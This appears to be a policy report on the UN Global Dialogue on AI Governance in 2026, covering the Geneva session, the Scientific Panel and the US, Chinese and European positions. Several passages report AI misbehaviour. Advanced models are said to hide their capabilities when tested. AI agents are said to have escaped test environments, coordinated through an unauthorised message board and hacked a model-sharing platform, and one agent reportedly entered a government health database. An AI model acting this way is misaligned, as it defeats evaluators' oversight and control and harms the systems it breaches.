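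By the deadline, the UN had received 1,532 submissions from governments, organisations and individuals. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked highly, as did AI's social, economic and cultural effects.

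These rankings are easy to over-interpret. On the form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, respondents could tick up to four of the seven topics but not rank them. A topic therefore presumably came "first" because more respondents ticked it, and a government could tick both capacity-building and safety. The question also combined urgency with what the respondent planned to work on. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, explained that its choices reflected what it could contribute. The UN has only 193 members, so most submissions must have come from respondents other than governments, and any overall total mainly reflects the views of those who chose to write in.

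But the difference matters for the second Dialogue. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) asked in a Brookings Institution briefing, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, how international bodies should prioritise the two objectives. Capacity-building starts with an advantage because only governments, not companies or campaign groups, will have a say in the common understandings.

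More than 500 submissions, about a third of the total, called for the process to continue after July. ITU described this as an area of consensus, which is too strong unless the other respondents did not raise the point.

The submissions cannot have had much influence on the clusters, which the co-chairs had drafted a month before the deadline. CCG and GNI (2026), a research centre in Delhi and an alliance that works on human rights in the technology industry, pointed out in their joint submission that the draft note with the clusters had come out after the submission form. Respondents therefore had to choose among seven topics that the co-chairs had already regrouped.

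### What governments wanted from the discussions

In May the co-chairs held "deep-dive" sessions on the content of the clusters. On 8 May the G77 said that capacity-building should include not only training but also research support, computing power, data, reliable energy and technology transfer on fair terms. It criticised measures that "restrict technology flows", which probably refers at least partly to export controls on advanced chips. It also said that poorer countries must not remain "mere consumers" of AI.

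The EU, speaking on 14 May, also supported capacity-building, but with more emphasis on the skills countries need to evaluate and question AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *AI governance priorities outlined by EU at UN dialogue*. It wanted audits, certification and ways of tracing how high-risk systems work. It also raised agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and argued that existing rules did not adequately settle who was accountable for them.

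Despite the differences in the rankings, both blocs worried that AI trained mostly on a few languages would serve speakers of other languages badly, and neither thought voluntary measures by companies were enough. Technology transfer will be harder to agree on, because it would require richer countries and their companies to give something up.

### Choosing the co-leads

On 13 May López and Tammsaar invited governments and stakeholders to apply to lead the four thematic discussions, as Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reported. Each discussion would have one leader from a government and one from outside government. Governments had to nominate a minister or someone of similar standing, and other organisations had to nominate a senior representative. The co-chairs later extended the deadline to 28 May, according to the UN.

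Many of the almost 200 applicants must have put themselves forward for more than one cluster, since the co-chairs counted 366 expressions of interest. Their letter of 8 June, published by the UN (2026), lists the eight people they chose:

| Cluster | From a government | From outside government |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opportunities and implications | Mark-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon | Rashid Khan, Yellow.ai, a software company |
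| 2. AI divides | Dominic Alexander Smith, Trinidad and Tobago | Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats |
| 3. Safety and interoperability | Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica | Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI, a non-profit with company and civil society members |
| 4. Human rights | Óscar López Águeda, Spain | Linda Bonyo, Lawyers Hub Africa, a legal organisation |

López and Tammsaar said they had considered expertise, gender, geography and the mix of stakeholders. Eight places were too few to balance all of these. Five of the eight were men. Two of the four governments came from Latin America and the Caribbean, and none came from Asia or Eastern Europe. Costa Rica and Spain had led the negotiations on resolution 79/325, so their governments already knew the process well. Neither the United States nor China had a place, which kept their rivalry out of the chairing but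 also meant that the two leading AI powers had no share of the responsibility.

The co-leads were to open the discussions, help finish the programmes and record the main ideas for possible follow-up. They had four weeks to prepare. The co-chairs told unsuccessful applicants they might still take part as speakers, panellists or moderators. Cha and Williams could use the same co-lead arrangement for the thematic discussions in New York, but not for the consultations on common understandings, which are for governments only.

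## July to September 2026: the Geneva session and what its co-chairs concluded

The first Dialogue met on 6 and 7 July 2026 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. Governments did not negotiate anything there. At a press briefing on the first day, transcribed in the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a reporter asked whether there would be a joint statement. López pointed to the summary that she and Tammsaar would write afterwards. She said that the summary and the Scientific Panel's report would be the basis for the common understandings in 2027.

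### Attendance and speakers

CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post by three legal scholars on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives a higher figure of more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states.

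The larger figure is probably the number of people who registered. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, told the opening ceremony that more than 4,000 people had registered, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. CADE's figure came out two months later with the co-chairs' summary, so it is more likely to be the number who attended.

At an event straight after the Dialogue, López and Tammsaar gave a much lower figure of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). This may have been a provisional count of people who had entered the building. In *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 1, Part 2*, Richardson, a delegate for an interfaith group, also put the number of countries at about 100. Tanner and colleagues wrote that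 all 193 UN members sat at the same table. All 193 were invited, but about 30 did not attend if CADE's figure is right.

The government segments consisted only of speeches, which the co-chairs had wanted to avoid. The UN's transcripts show 56 speakers in about three and a half hours. Each country had three minutes, and heads of state and blocs had five, after which the microphone switched off automatically. The G77 and American speakers both ran out of time mid-sentence. On the second afternoon the co-chairs apologised to delegations still waiting to speak, according to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. Governments could submit written statements instead.

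The presidents of Estonia, Georgia and Iceland spoke, as did the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini. Most of the other speakers were ministers. China sent its minister of industry and information technology. The United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues describe this as participation "at the working level".

People from outside government had less time to speak. On the first day, the co-chairs took five speakers from the floor before a panel discussion. One of them, who runs a youth organisation, asked everyone aged 30 or under to stand and counted about 10 or 15. According to the United Nations, those who spoke from the floor in the thematic discussions had signed up beforehand. This kept the discussions orderly but made it harder for governments and others to answer each other.

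At the opening, Guterres called for common ways to test the most advanced AI systems and for humans to make the final decision in fields such as justice, health care and policing. He said he would soon send the General Assembly his recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He also wanted AI companies to disclose their carbon emissions and their use of water and land.

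Guterres's newest proposal was an AI Child Safety Pledge. Companies would have to test any system that children can reach, stop their AI from producing sexual images of children, and connect a child in distress to a person who can help. Although the Dialogue covers only civilian AI, he also called for a ban on weapons that choose and attack people without human control. The Dialogue had no procedure for approving or rejecting any of these proposals.

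### The Scientific Panel's preliminary report

Before the ministers spoke, the Scientific Panel's co-chairs, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, presented its preliminary report. The panel's 40 experts had written it after about six weeks of debate in seven working groups. The first two figures in the table come from Tanner and colleagues' account of the report, and the others from the experts' presentations.

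| Subject | Finding |
|---|---|
| Concentration | Among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power and China about 15 per cent |
| Speed | AI agents' capacity for software tasks is doubling roughly every four to seven months |
| Security | In some studies, up to 84 per cent of attacks on AI coding agents succeeded |
| Children | People have manipulated images of an estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries |
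| Public life | In 2024, 38 countries recorded cases of AI impersonating public officials |
| Language | There are over 7,000 languages, but current AI serves only a handful; at least 1,000 more have the foundations it needs |
| Science | Three million researchers use an AI program that has predicted the structures of over 200 million proteins |

Bengio told delegates that there was still no known technical way to guarantee that AI would follow human instructions, norms or laws. Some advanced models had detected that they were being tested and had hidden what they could do. This makes safety tests less reliable, and many proposals for international cooperation on AI depend on them. The Panel also warned that if policymakers wait for clear evidence, it may come too late to act on.

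The experts were more cautious about jobs. They had found some evidence of falling employment among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI, but studies in Denmark showed almost no effect. Most of the economic evidence came from rich countries, large firms and English-speaking workplaces, so it is of little use for judging AI's economic effects in G77 countries.

The finding most important to developing countries was that access to AI does not guarantee any benefit from it. One working group described how AI had helped screen 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes. The screening prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the patients it identified. A country without such clinics could buy the same software and gain little.

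Ressa called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because all 40 experts had to agree on them. She and Bengio declined to recommend policies, which the resolution rules out. But Bengio said that the world was on a "seriously dangerous" path and that governments needed to "wake up".

#### The Panel's independence

On 8 July Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and three colleagues argued in the online magazine Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report "does not establish its independence". Tanner and colleagues list the article among their sources. On 6 July Ressa had told delegates that the experts had "answered to no government and no organization", but she gave outsiders no way to check this.

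The Panel's rules on disclosure and membership give it some protection. The need for consensus also stops any one member from inserting a convenient claim, although it may let a member keep an inconvenient one out. Some of the experts come from industry, as Ressa acknowledged. When an expert from China presented one group's findings, the speech included a sentence praising China's work with the UN to help developing countries, according to the interpreter's English. Governments that already distrust the Panel will notice even one sentence like that.

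In its written statement, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the EU calls it "critical" that the Panel's experts can work "free of any external pressure or influence". Their independence will come up again before the New York session, because the Panel's next annual report will inform that session. In the meantime, the experts plan shorter briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different approaches to AI governance work.

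### What governments said

Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue". The group wanted capacity-building to be a permanent part of international cooperation, with voluntary funding. It asked for UN bodies to work together more coherently and for the Dialogue to connect discussion with implementation. Its speaker also said the Scientific Panel had confirmed many of the concerns developing countries had been raising, particularly about how few countries and companies control the technology.

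Zambia spoke for a smaller coalition, the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. The group said every country has an equal right to develop and use AI, and wanted the UN to have "the central coordinating role" in international development cooperation. It opposed "unilateral economic measures" that break international law. Its proposal that countries share their tools for assessing risks and their data from safety tests received less attention.

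China's minister called the UN the "primary channel" for governing AI. He promised to work through the Group of Friends to help other countries, especially developing ones, and presented open-source AI as belonging to all humanity. He said models such as DeepSeek had already made AI cheaper to adopt.

Strickland's speech for the United States was about adopting AI. She said governments should use it themselves and build public trust in it, and companies should be a "core partner" in security because they understand the technology better than officials do. She described voluntary cooperation between government and industry as the only approach to AI security "agile enough" to work without holding back innovation. In the transcript of her remarks, she does not mention the UN, the Dialogue or the Scientific Panel. She hoped that spreading American AI would lead to "bilateral diplomacy", which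 would leave the UN without much of a role.

Roberto Viola, a senior European Commission official, spoke for the EU and its member states. He described the EU's rules, which apply only where the risks are high or unacceptable, and offered to share its experience of writing them. In its written statement, the EU also warned against a "race to the bottom" in which countries pursue technical advances whatever the consequences.

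Smaller and poorer countries wanted different things. Eswatini's prime minister said that voluntary principles were not enough and asked for rules that countries could enforce. Cambodia wanted AI governance to "enable" the technology's potential, "not constrain it". Bahrain said it was exploring a study for a global AI treaty. Malawi's minister described the difficulty of meeting the same standards as rich countries without the electricity, computing power or skills. He said his country could either accept dangerous systems or be left behind. Indonesia's minister called for "capacity before compliance".

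Germany's minister said nearly the opposite, that safety "cannot be added at the end". The two positions are compatible in principle, since a country can build capacity with systems that are already safe. They conflict when there is too little money for both, or when governments have to decide which to put first in a text.

### Human rights and access to AI

Governments also differed over whether to mention human rights. The EJIL: Talk! analysis found no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of the G77, the Group of Friends, Türkiye or Japan, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay all spoke of AI "grounded in international human rights law". It concluded that the need for an approach based on human rights "divides jurisdictions".

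Their examples suggest that the divide is less deep than it looks. Uruguay mentioned human rights in its own statement but not in the one it delivered for the G77. A statement on behalf of so many countries can include only what none of them is determined to keep out. Several other G77 members, including India, Indonesia, Guatemala and Qatar, mentioned human rights in their own statements. Japan did not, but its statement was short, and it seems unlikely that a wealthy democracy would leave them out on principle.

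Still, the G77 speaks as a bloc in UN negotiations, so Cha and Williams are likely to hear the version without human rights first. They would need either to persuade the group to accept what many of its members say individually, or to use wording on human rights that governments have already agreed elsewhere, such as in Resolution 79/325, which includes human rights among its seven topics.

The scholars saw more promise in access to AI. They wrote that access, together with help for governments to set the conditions for it, was the one recurring theme that "could actually deliver some commitments". It also fits the UN's existing work on development. Nearly every speaker supported access in some form, including Strickland, who said the Trump administration was "passionate" about sharing the benefits of American AI.

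Speakers meant different things by "access". The United States wants partner countries to adopt American chips, models and applications. China offers models that anyone can download. The G77 wants technology transfer, finance and enough expertise to build and regulate AI. A country that depends on a foreign supplier has access in the American sense but might have very little of what the G77 wants.

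A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation said that if a donor pays for a health ministry to use a foreign model on a foreign company's servers, the ministry may lose the service when the grant ends. The head of Amini AI, a company that works with governments in developing countries, described a different arrangement in Barbados, where the company had digitised millions of government records and kept them on infrastructure that the government controls. Its contracts also require it to train local staff, usually over two or three years, and then hand the systems over. This was the company's own account, but governments could turn practical examples like it into a shared standard for AI assistance.

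### The co-chairs' summary

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). It describes the preparations and the discussions, and suggests where the process should go next. Its main conclusions are the four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network reproduces:

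1. AI has great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI. Investment, cooperation and access to technology are therefore "essential".
3. Human rights, and especially the protection of children, "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle".
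4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform" for countries and others to work together.

López and Tammsaar handled the disagreements in Geneva through their choice of wording. They included human rights, as the EU wanted, but used "considered", which is weaker than "grounded in". They accepted much of the G77's case on inequality, but wrote of "access to relevant technologies" where the group had asked for technology transfer. They gave the UN a role as host, which is a smaller role than the "primary channel" China wanted but a larger one than any in Strickland's speech.

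None of the four areas is about safety, although the third thematic discussion was on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and most groups other than governments had put safety first in the consultations. The only related points are the need to weigh risks, the protection of children and a reference to "interoperable approaches". The four areas do not mention testing advanced models, which Guterres had asked for and which the Panel had shown to be getting harder.

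López and Tammsaar may have thought that governments were too far apart on safety, given that the United States supports only voluntary cooperation with companies. Or they may have considered safety part of the other areas. The omission looked more serious by the end of September, when, as the Center on International Cooperation noted, leading researchers and technology executives were publicly arguing over whether AI development should slow down.

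#### What governments had not settled

The summary also identifies gaps that governments still have to close. The speeches in Geneva show how wide the gaps are, and they fall into three main groups.

Governments differed over the scope of the discussion. Luxembourg's prime minister raised the military use of AI and said countries must be prepared to adopt binding rules where voluntary principles fall short. Iraq's minister also wanted to keep AI away from weapons. The resolution does not allow the Dialogue to pursue either point. The environment is within the Dialogue's scope, but the G77 had complained before the session that it had no clear place in the programme, and it has no clear place in the four areas either.

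The second area of convergence reflects a widely shared concern about inequality, but it leaves open whether capacity-building should take priority over safety or human rights when money is short.

Governments probably disagreed most about institutions. Pakistan and Zimbabwe supported the proposed Global Fund for AI. Portugal wanted the UN, the EU and the OECD each to work within its own field of expertise. The Dutch minister wanted national rules that work together, but not "one rulebook for the world". The fourth area of convergence is compatible with all of these positions because it does not assign a task to any institution.

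#### What passes to the second session

The governments in Geneva adopted no text, and the four areas have no formal authority over the second session. Individual speakers called for an inclusive, beneficial AI governance system, but *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, attributed that call to the Dialogue itself.

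Child protection looks like the easiest place to start. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it stood out among the themes López and Tammsaar highlighted. Tammsaar, who was also president of the executive board of UNICEF, the UN children's agency, told reporters that countries could put aside political differences on the subject. The speeches support this. Strickland said the planned American policy framework would protect children, Indonesia described its limits on social media accounts for under-16s, and the EU asked governments to act "decisively". France and Iraq also made it a priority. UNESCO said it was beginning to consider a new international instrument on children and AI.

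Even on protecting children, governments agree more on the aim than on who should act. Guterres addressed his pledge mainly to companies, and when a reporter asked whether it was ready for endorsement, neither Baerbock nor the co-chairs gave a date. Governments could easily reach a common understanding that children need protection, but the United States would find it much harder to accept one that required companies to test their products and submit to independent oversight.

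Gill told delegates that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which he heads, would take over from ITU and UNESCO as coordinator of the secretariat for the New York session. The new co-chairs, Cha and Williams, therefore have to learn their jobs while working with a new lead office, though ITU and UNESCO are to remain involved.

### Assessments of the session

Civil society groups welcomed the session but found serious faults in it. Five coalitions published a joint assessment through the Global Network Initiative on 31 July, before the summary came out. They praised López and Tammsaar for involving people from outside government, but said that women and Indigenous Peoples had too little representation, that some of the discussions neglected human rights, and that governments and other participants had few chances to engage directly. They also made basic requests, such as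 asking organisers to tell speakers when they are on the speakers' list.

The coalitions wanted the summary to state that international human rights law already applies to AI. They asked for a precautionary approach, under which developers would address possible harms before the evidence is complete. They also wanted a list of uses that governments should ban or suspend, such as biometric mass surveillance and AI that enables lethal force. The four areas of convergence include none of this, although the third keeps human rights on the agenda. The coalitions were asking López and Tammsaar to report agreement on points that many governments had not supported. If the co-chairs had done so, governments could have dismissed the whole summary as unreliable.

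The scholars at EJIL: Talk! doubted that governments could reach a common understanding through general principles of AI governance. "Dialogues are not concurrent monologues", they wrote, and they thought participants needed at least a shared idea of the problem. Their argument for concentrating on access is tactically persuasive, but common understandings that dealt only with access would help AI spread and barely address the dangers that the Scientific Panel had described.

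Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation, who had co-written the January proposal for a Roadmap, was more positive. He thought the first round had established a process open to every country, tested its format and identified broad areas of convergence. But he also thought that the presence of every country, which gives the Dialogue its legitimacy, makes it hard to agree on anything beyond the "lowest common denominator". He expected the months between the sessions to decide whether the second could do better.

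Policy specialists were also divided at a 23 July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarised. Several called the outcome "glass-half-full". They liked that the Panel had moved the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and some saw Geneva as the first real opportunity for developing countries to influence global AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract and thought the next steps were unclear, partly because the UN's leadership was about to change.

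The Geneva session did well by the standards that Tammsaar and the EU set for it. Tammsaar said at the opening that the aim was "not to eliminate differences, but to better understand them". In its written statement, the EU set a similar test of whether the session clarified the opportunities and challenges, and whether participants were willing to keep working together. More than 160 countries came, the United States and China both spoke, and nobody walked out or tried to end the process. The Scientific Panel gave every delegation the same evidence.

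The session achieved little by the G77's standard of implementation, although UN agencies launched an improved online directory of their AI projects, with a new section on training and fellowships. Only 87 of the 623 capacity-building initiatives across the UN system involved more than one UN body, according to the agencies' own figures, which confirmed the G77's concern about coherence. The Global Fund was still a proposal, and Baerbock could not say how large it would be.

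The case for calling Geneva a success is stronger, because the Assembly had asked the first co-chairs only to hold a discussion and summarise it. They did both, at the first meeting of its kind and with no new budget. But the absence of open conflict is weak evidence that governments can agree on a text, because each could state its position for three minutes without conceding anything.

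## September 2025 to October 2026: how the major powers treated a UN role in AI

Outside Geneva, governments were blunter about whether the UN should have a role in AI. Between September 2025 and October 2026, the United States repeatedly rejected global governance of AI. China supported a UN role but also founded its own AI organisation. Most other governments wanted the UN involved, though for different reasons. Cha and Williams now need all these governments to agree on a text.

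### The American objection

The United States set out its position on 24 September 2025, the day before the Dialogue's launch, at a UN Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, noted that the United States had taken a different tone in the past.

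Only a month earlier, the United States had let resolution 79/325 pass without asking for a vote. American diplomats may have thought the resolution harmless because it gave the Dialogue and the Panel no power over companies.

Kratsios's objection was partly commercial. He wanted American AI to become the global standard and offered to help partner countries build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on American infrastructure, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research centre. International rules written elsewhere could hinder this. He also doubted that AI posed the kind of danger that would justify them, and called existential risk an "ideological fixation".

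Other American officials repeated the point. In a 2025 statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States called efforts to control AI through the UN "counterproductive" and said AI governance must respect national sovereignty. Common Dreams reported that Kratsios told an audience in New Delhi in early 2026 that "we totally reject global governance of AI". Axios (2025) had already warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

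### The vote on the Scientific Panel

In February 2026 the General Assembly considered the Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the Scientific Panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the UN account. She said the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

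The Assembly appointed the experts by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, saying the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a major state-owned bank.

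The remaining 72 members did not vote. This is weak evidence of opposition, since governments miss UN votes for many reasons, but the 117 votes came from only about three-fifths of the membership.

The Panel's supporters wanted different things from it. Cyprus, speaking for the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada and South Korea, stressed the experts' independence. The United Kingdom asked the Panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreements. China wanted capacity-building to be a "core issue" in the Panel's work. The G77 regretted that the United States had called for a vote.

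The United States could not stop the appointments, but it had shown that it would force a vote it was certain to lose. Cha and Williams therefore cannot assume that a text with overwhelming support will pass by consensus.

### Pax Silica and the White House accord

The Trump administration has meanwhile built its own arrangements. In December 2025, the State Department used a non-binding declaration to launch Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI technology and rare earths, the metals that many electronic components need. According to Tanner and colleagues, ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a "pro-growth" approach to AI.

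On 1 July the State Department invited applications for Pax Silica funding. It expected to make three agreements, with amounts ranging from $1 million to $50 million. The department wants a digital system that would track chips and critical minerals and speed up their shipment, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

Unlike the Dialogue, Pax Silica deals mainly with who makes and receives the hardware, and much less with how governments should handle AI's risks. Governments can take part in both. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue's Geneva session, and Costa Rica, which had helped lead the negotiations on resolution 79/325, joined at the same time. But Pax Silica gives American diplomats something to offer smaller countries, while the Dialogue has no budget.

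On safety, the administration prefers voluntary arrangements with companies. Under an executive order of 2 June 2026, AI developers can choose to give the US government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licensing. On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

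The accord may change how these companies work more than anything the Dialogue could agree on, because the companies signed it. But it is between one government and a few firms, so other countries whose hospitals or banks use the same models have no say in what the companies promise.

### China's support for the UN and its own organisation

China took the opposite position at the Security Council debate in September 2025. Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). China has good reason to prefer the UN, where it often negotiates alongside the G77. The G77's members are a majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's objections to restrictions on technology exports.

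But China has also been building an institution outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted the idea at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. Twenty-nine countries, about 15 per cent of the UN's membership, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, during China's annual AI conference.

The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and will help developing countries build, use and govern AI, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026). Its principles include respect for national sovereignty and "the diversity of civilizations". Any country can join. The organisation is also meant to keep in contact with other international bodies and look for ways to work with them.

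Tanner and colleagues see this as part of an attempt to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. The Chinese hosts tried to avoid that impression. Guterres attended the conference, and the chair's statement supports the UN's "central role" and calls for the Dialogue and the Panel to play "their due roles", without explaining what those roles are.

Both accounts could be right, since China may want the UN to agree on general principles while the new organisation runs the projects. But the Dialogue and the new organisation overlap on capacity-building, which many governments care about most. A permanent organisation with a headquarters and a powerful sponsor could offer training and computing power sooner than a UN forum that relies on donations. If it does, some developing countries may put less effort into the Dialogue's common understandings.

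The chair's statement also indicates what China might accept in New York. It calls for AI to remain under human control, for leading companies to equip their models with guardrails, and for clear limits on what AI agents can decide. These points are fairly close to European views. The statement mentions workers' rights and equal rights for countries, but not human rights as such. It is the host's own document and does not commit the other governments that attended.

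### Europe and the developing countries

The EU has joined or supported most of these efforts. It defended the Scientific Panel in February and joined Pax Silica in June. In summer 2026 it postponed its own AI law's requirements for high-risk systems by 16 months. The delay makes it harder for European diplomats to present the law as a model for other countries, especially those with far fewer officials to enforce such a law.

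Some European leaders wanted to go further on the most advanced models. On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The appeal warned that capable AI systems had recently got around safeguards during testing and exploited vulnerabilities. Its signatories wanted mandatory testing and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. At its launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries had signed (President of the Republic of Finland, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). By the next day, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026).

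Most of the countries that signed the appeal were European, and neither the United States nor China supported it. The signatories therefore had little direct authority over the companies that worried them most. But they gave Cha and Williams a ready-made proposal on safety, which was not among the four areas of convergence that the first co-chairs identified in Geneva.

Developing countries were more concerned about being left out. The G77 repeated its demand for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would guarantee them a fair part in shaping AI governance just before the February vote. At the General Assembly in September, Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, accused a handful of technology companies of running "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its Panel, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

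The G77's common statements hide differences in its members' foreign policies. Paraguay, a member, voted against the Panel. Five other members, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama, joined Pax Silica in June. These governments may still support the group's position on capacity-building, but they have more to lose than Brazil does from a confrontation with Washington over regulation.

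### AI at the UN in September 2026

Every September, presidents, prime ministers and ministers speak in the General Assembly's general debate. In 2026, 128 of the 194 speakers mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. The Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said more delegations had discussed AI than climate change or human rights, according to Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026).

Guterres proposed an international framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. In his speech on 22 September, Trump dismissed international control of AI as a "globalist scheme". He said he would encourage AI and "not rein it in", but promised to watch it closely. He compared people who warned that AI could kill everyone with those who had warned about global warming (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*).

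French President Emmanuel Macron took a position between the two. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and AI models, and said governments must be able to audit models without depending on a few private companies. He also said France intended to compete to build the most advanced systems.

#### The Security Council meeting

The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, convened a meeting on the risks of advanced AI. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), it was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility of people losing control of them.

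Recent incidents had made the subject harder to dismiss. In July a group of AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Scientific Panel described the incident in a brief published as the Assembly's session opened. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

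The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke, along with Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what three of them asked governments to do:

- Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design.
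- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring what AI systems can do and how risky they are. He also asked for quick incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about threats.
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for governments to evaluate advanced models and verify the results.

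Governments disagreed more than the speakers they had invited. Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and wanted public oversight of technology companies, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). According to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), France's foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN, while Russia's deputy ambassador said each state should decide its own controls. Russia also insisted that any dialogue be among governments and based on consensus.

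The American and Russian positions on national sovereignty were therefore quite similar. Russia's insistence on consensus would also make the common understandings harder to reach.

#### The American-Chinese channel

Three days later, after Trump and Xi met in Washington, the United States and China announced a channel for handling AI incidents. Officials would discuss AI's risks and benefits at a meeting in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the White House called these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

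The channel covers part of what Bengio and Altman had asked the Security Council for, but it includes only two countries. Neither government has promised to share what it learns through the channel with anyone else. Joris de Mooij of the Center on International Cooperation suggested that deals like this one, and coalitions like the one behind the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, might eventually be brought together in the UN's universal forums.

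Guterres, one of the Dialogue's strongest supporters, leaves office at the end of December 2026. His successor will have been in the post for only four months when the New York session opens.

### Can the Dialogue achieve much without the United States?

Sceptics can argue that a universal forum without firm American backing will achieve little, and on the safety of the most advanced models, the record mostly supports them. The United States has most of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers, and the companies that spoke to the Security Council about frontier risks are mostly American. A UN text calling for mandatory tests would have little effect on these companies if the US government refused to require any. When the Trump administration wanted to discuss AI incidents with China, it did so directly.

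The argument is weaker for the Dialogue's other work. The G77 would like American help with that work but does not need American permission. The Panel took office within minutes of the American vote against it, published a preliminary report less than five months later, and gave every government an account of the Hugging Face attack. Developing countries can also get training, finance and open models from outside the United States.

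American companies have not followed their government's line either. Executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic sit on an AI commission that ITU helped launch in July 2026. These companies evidently think the UN is worth their time, though some may hope to shape the rules in their own favour. They also sell abroad, where other governments can set conditions regardless of US policy.

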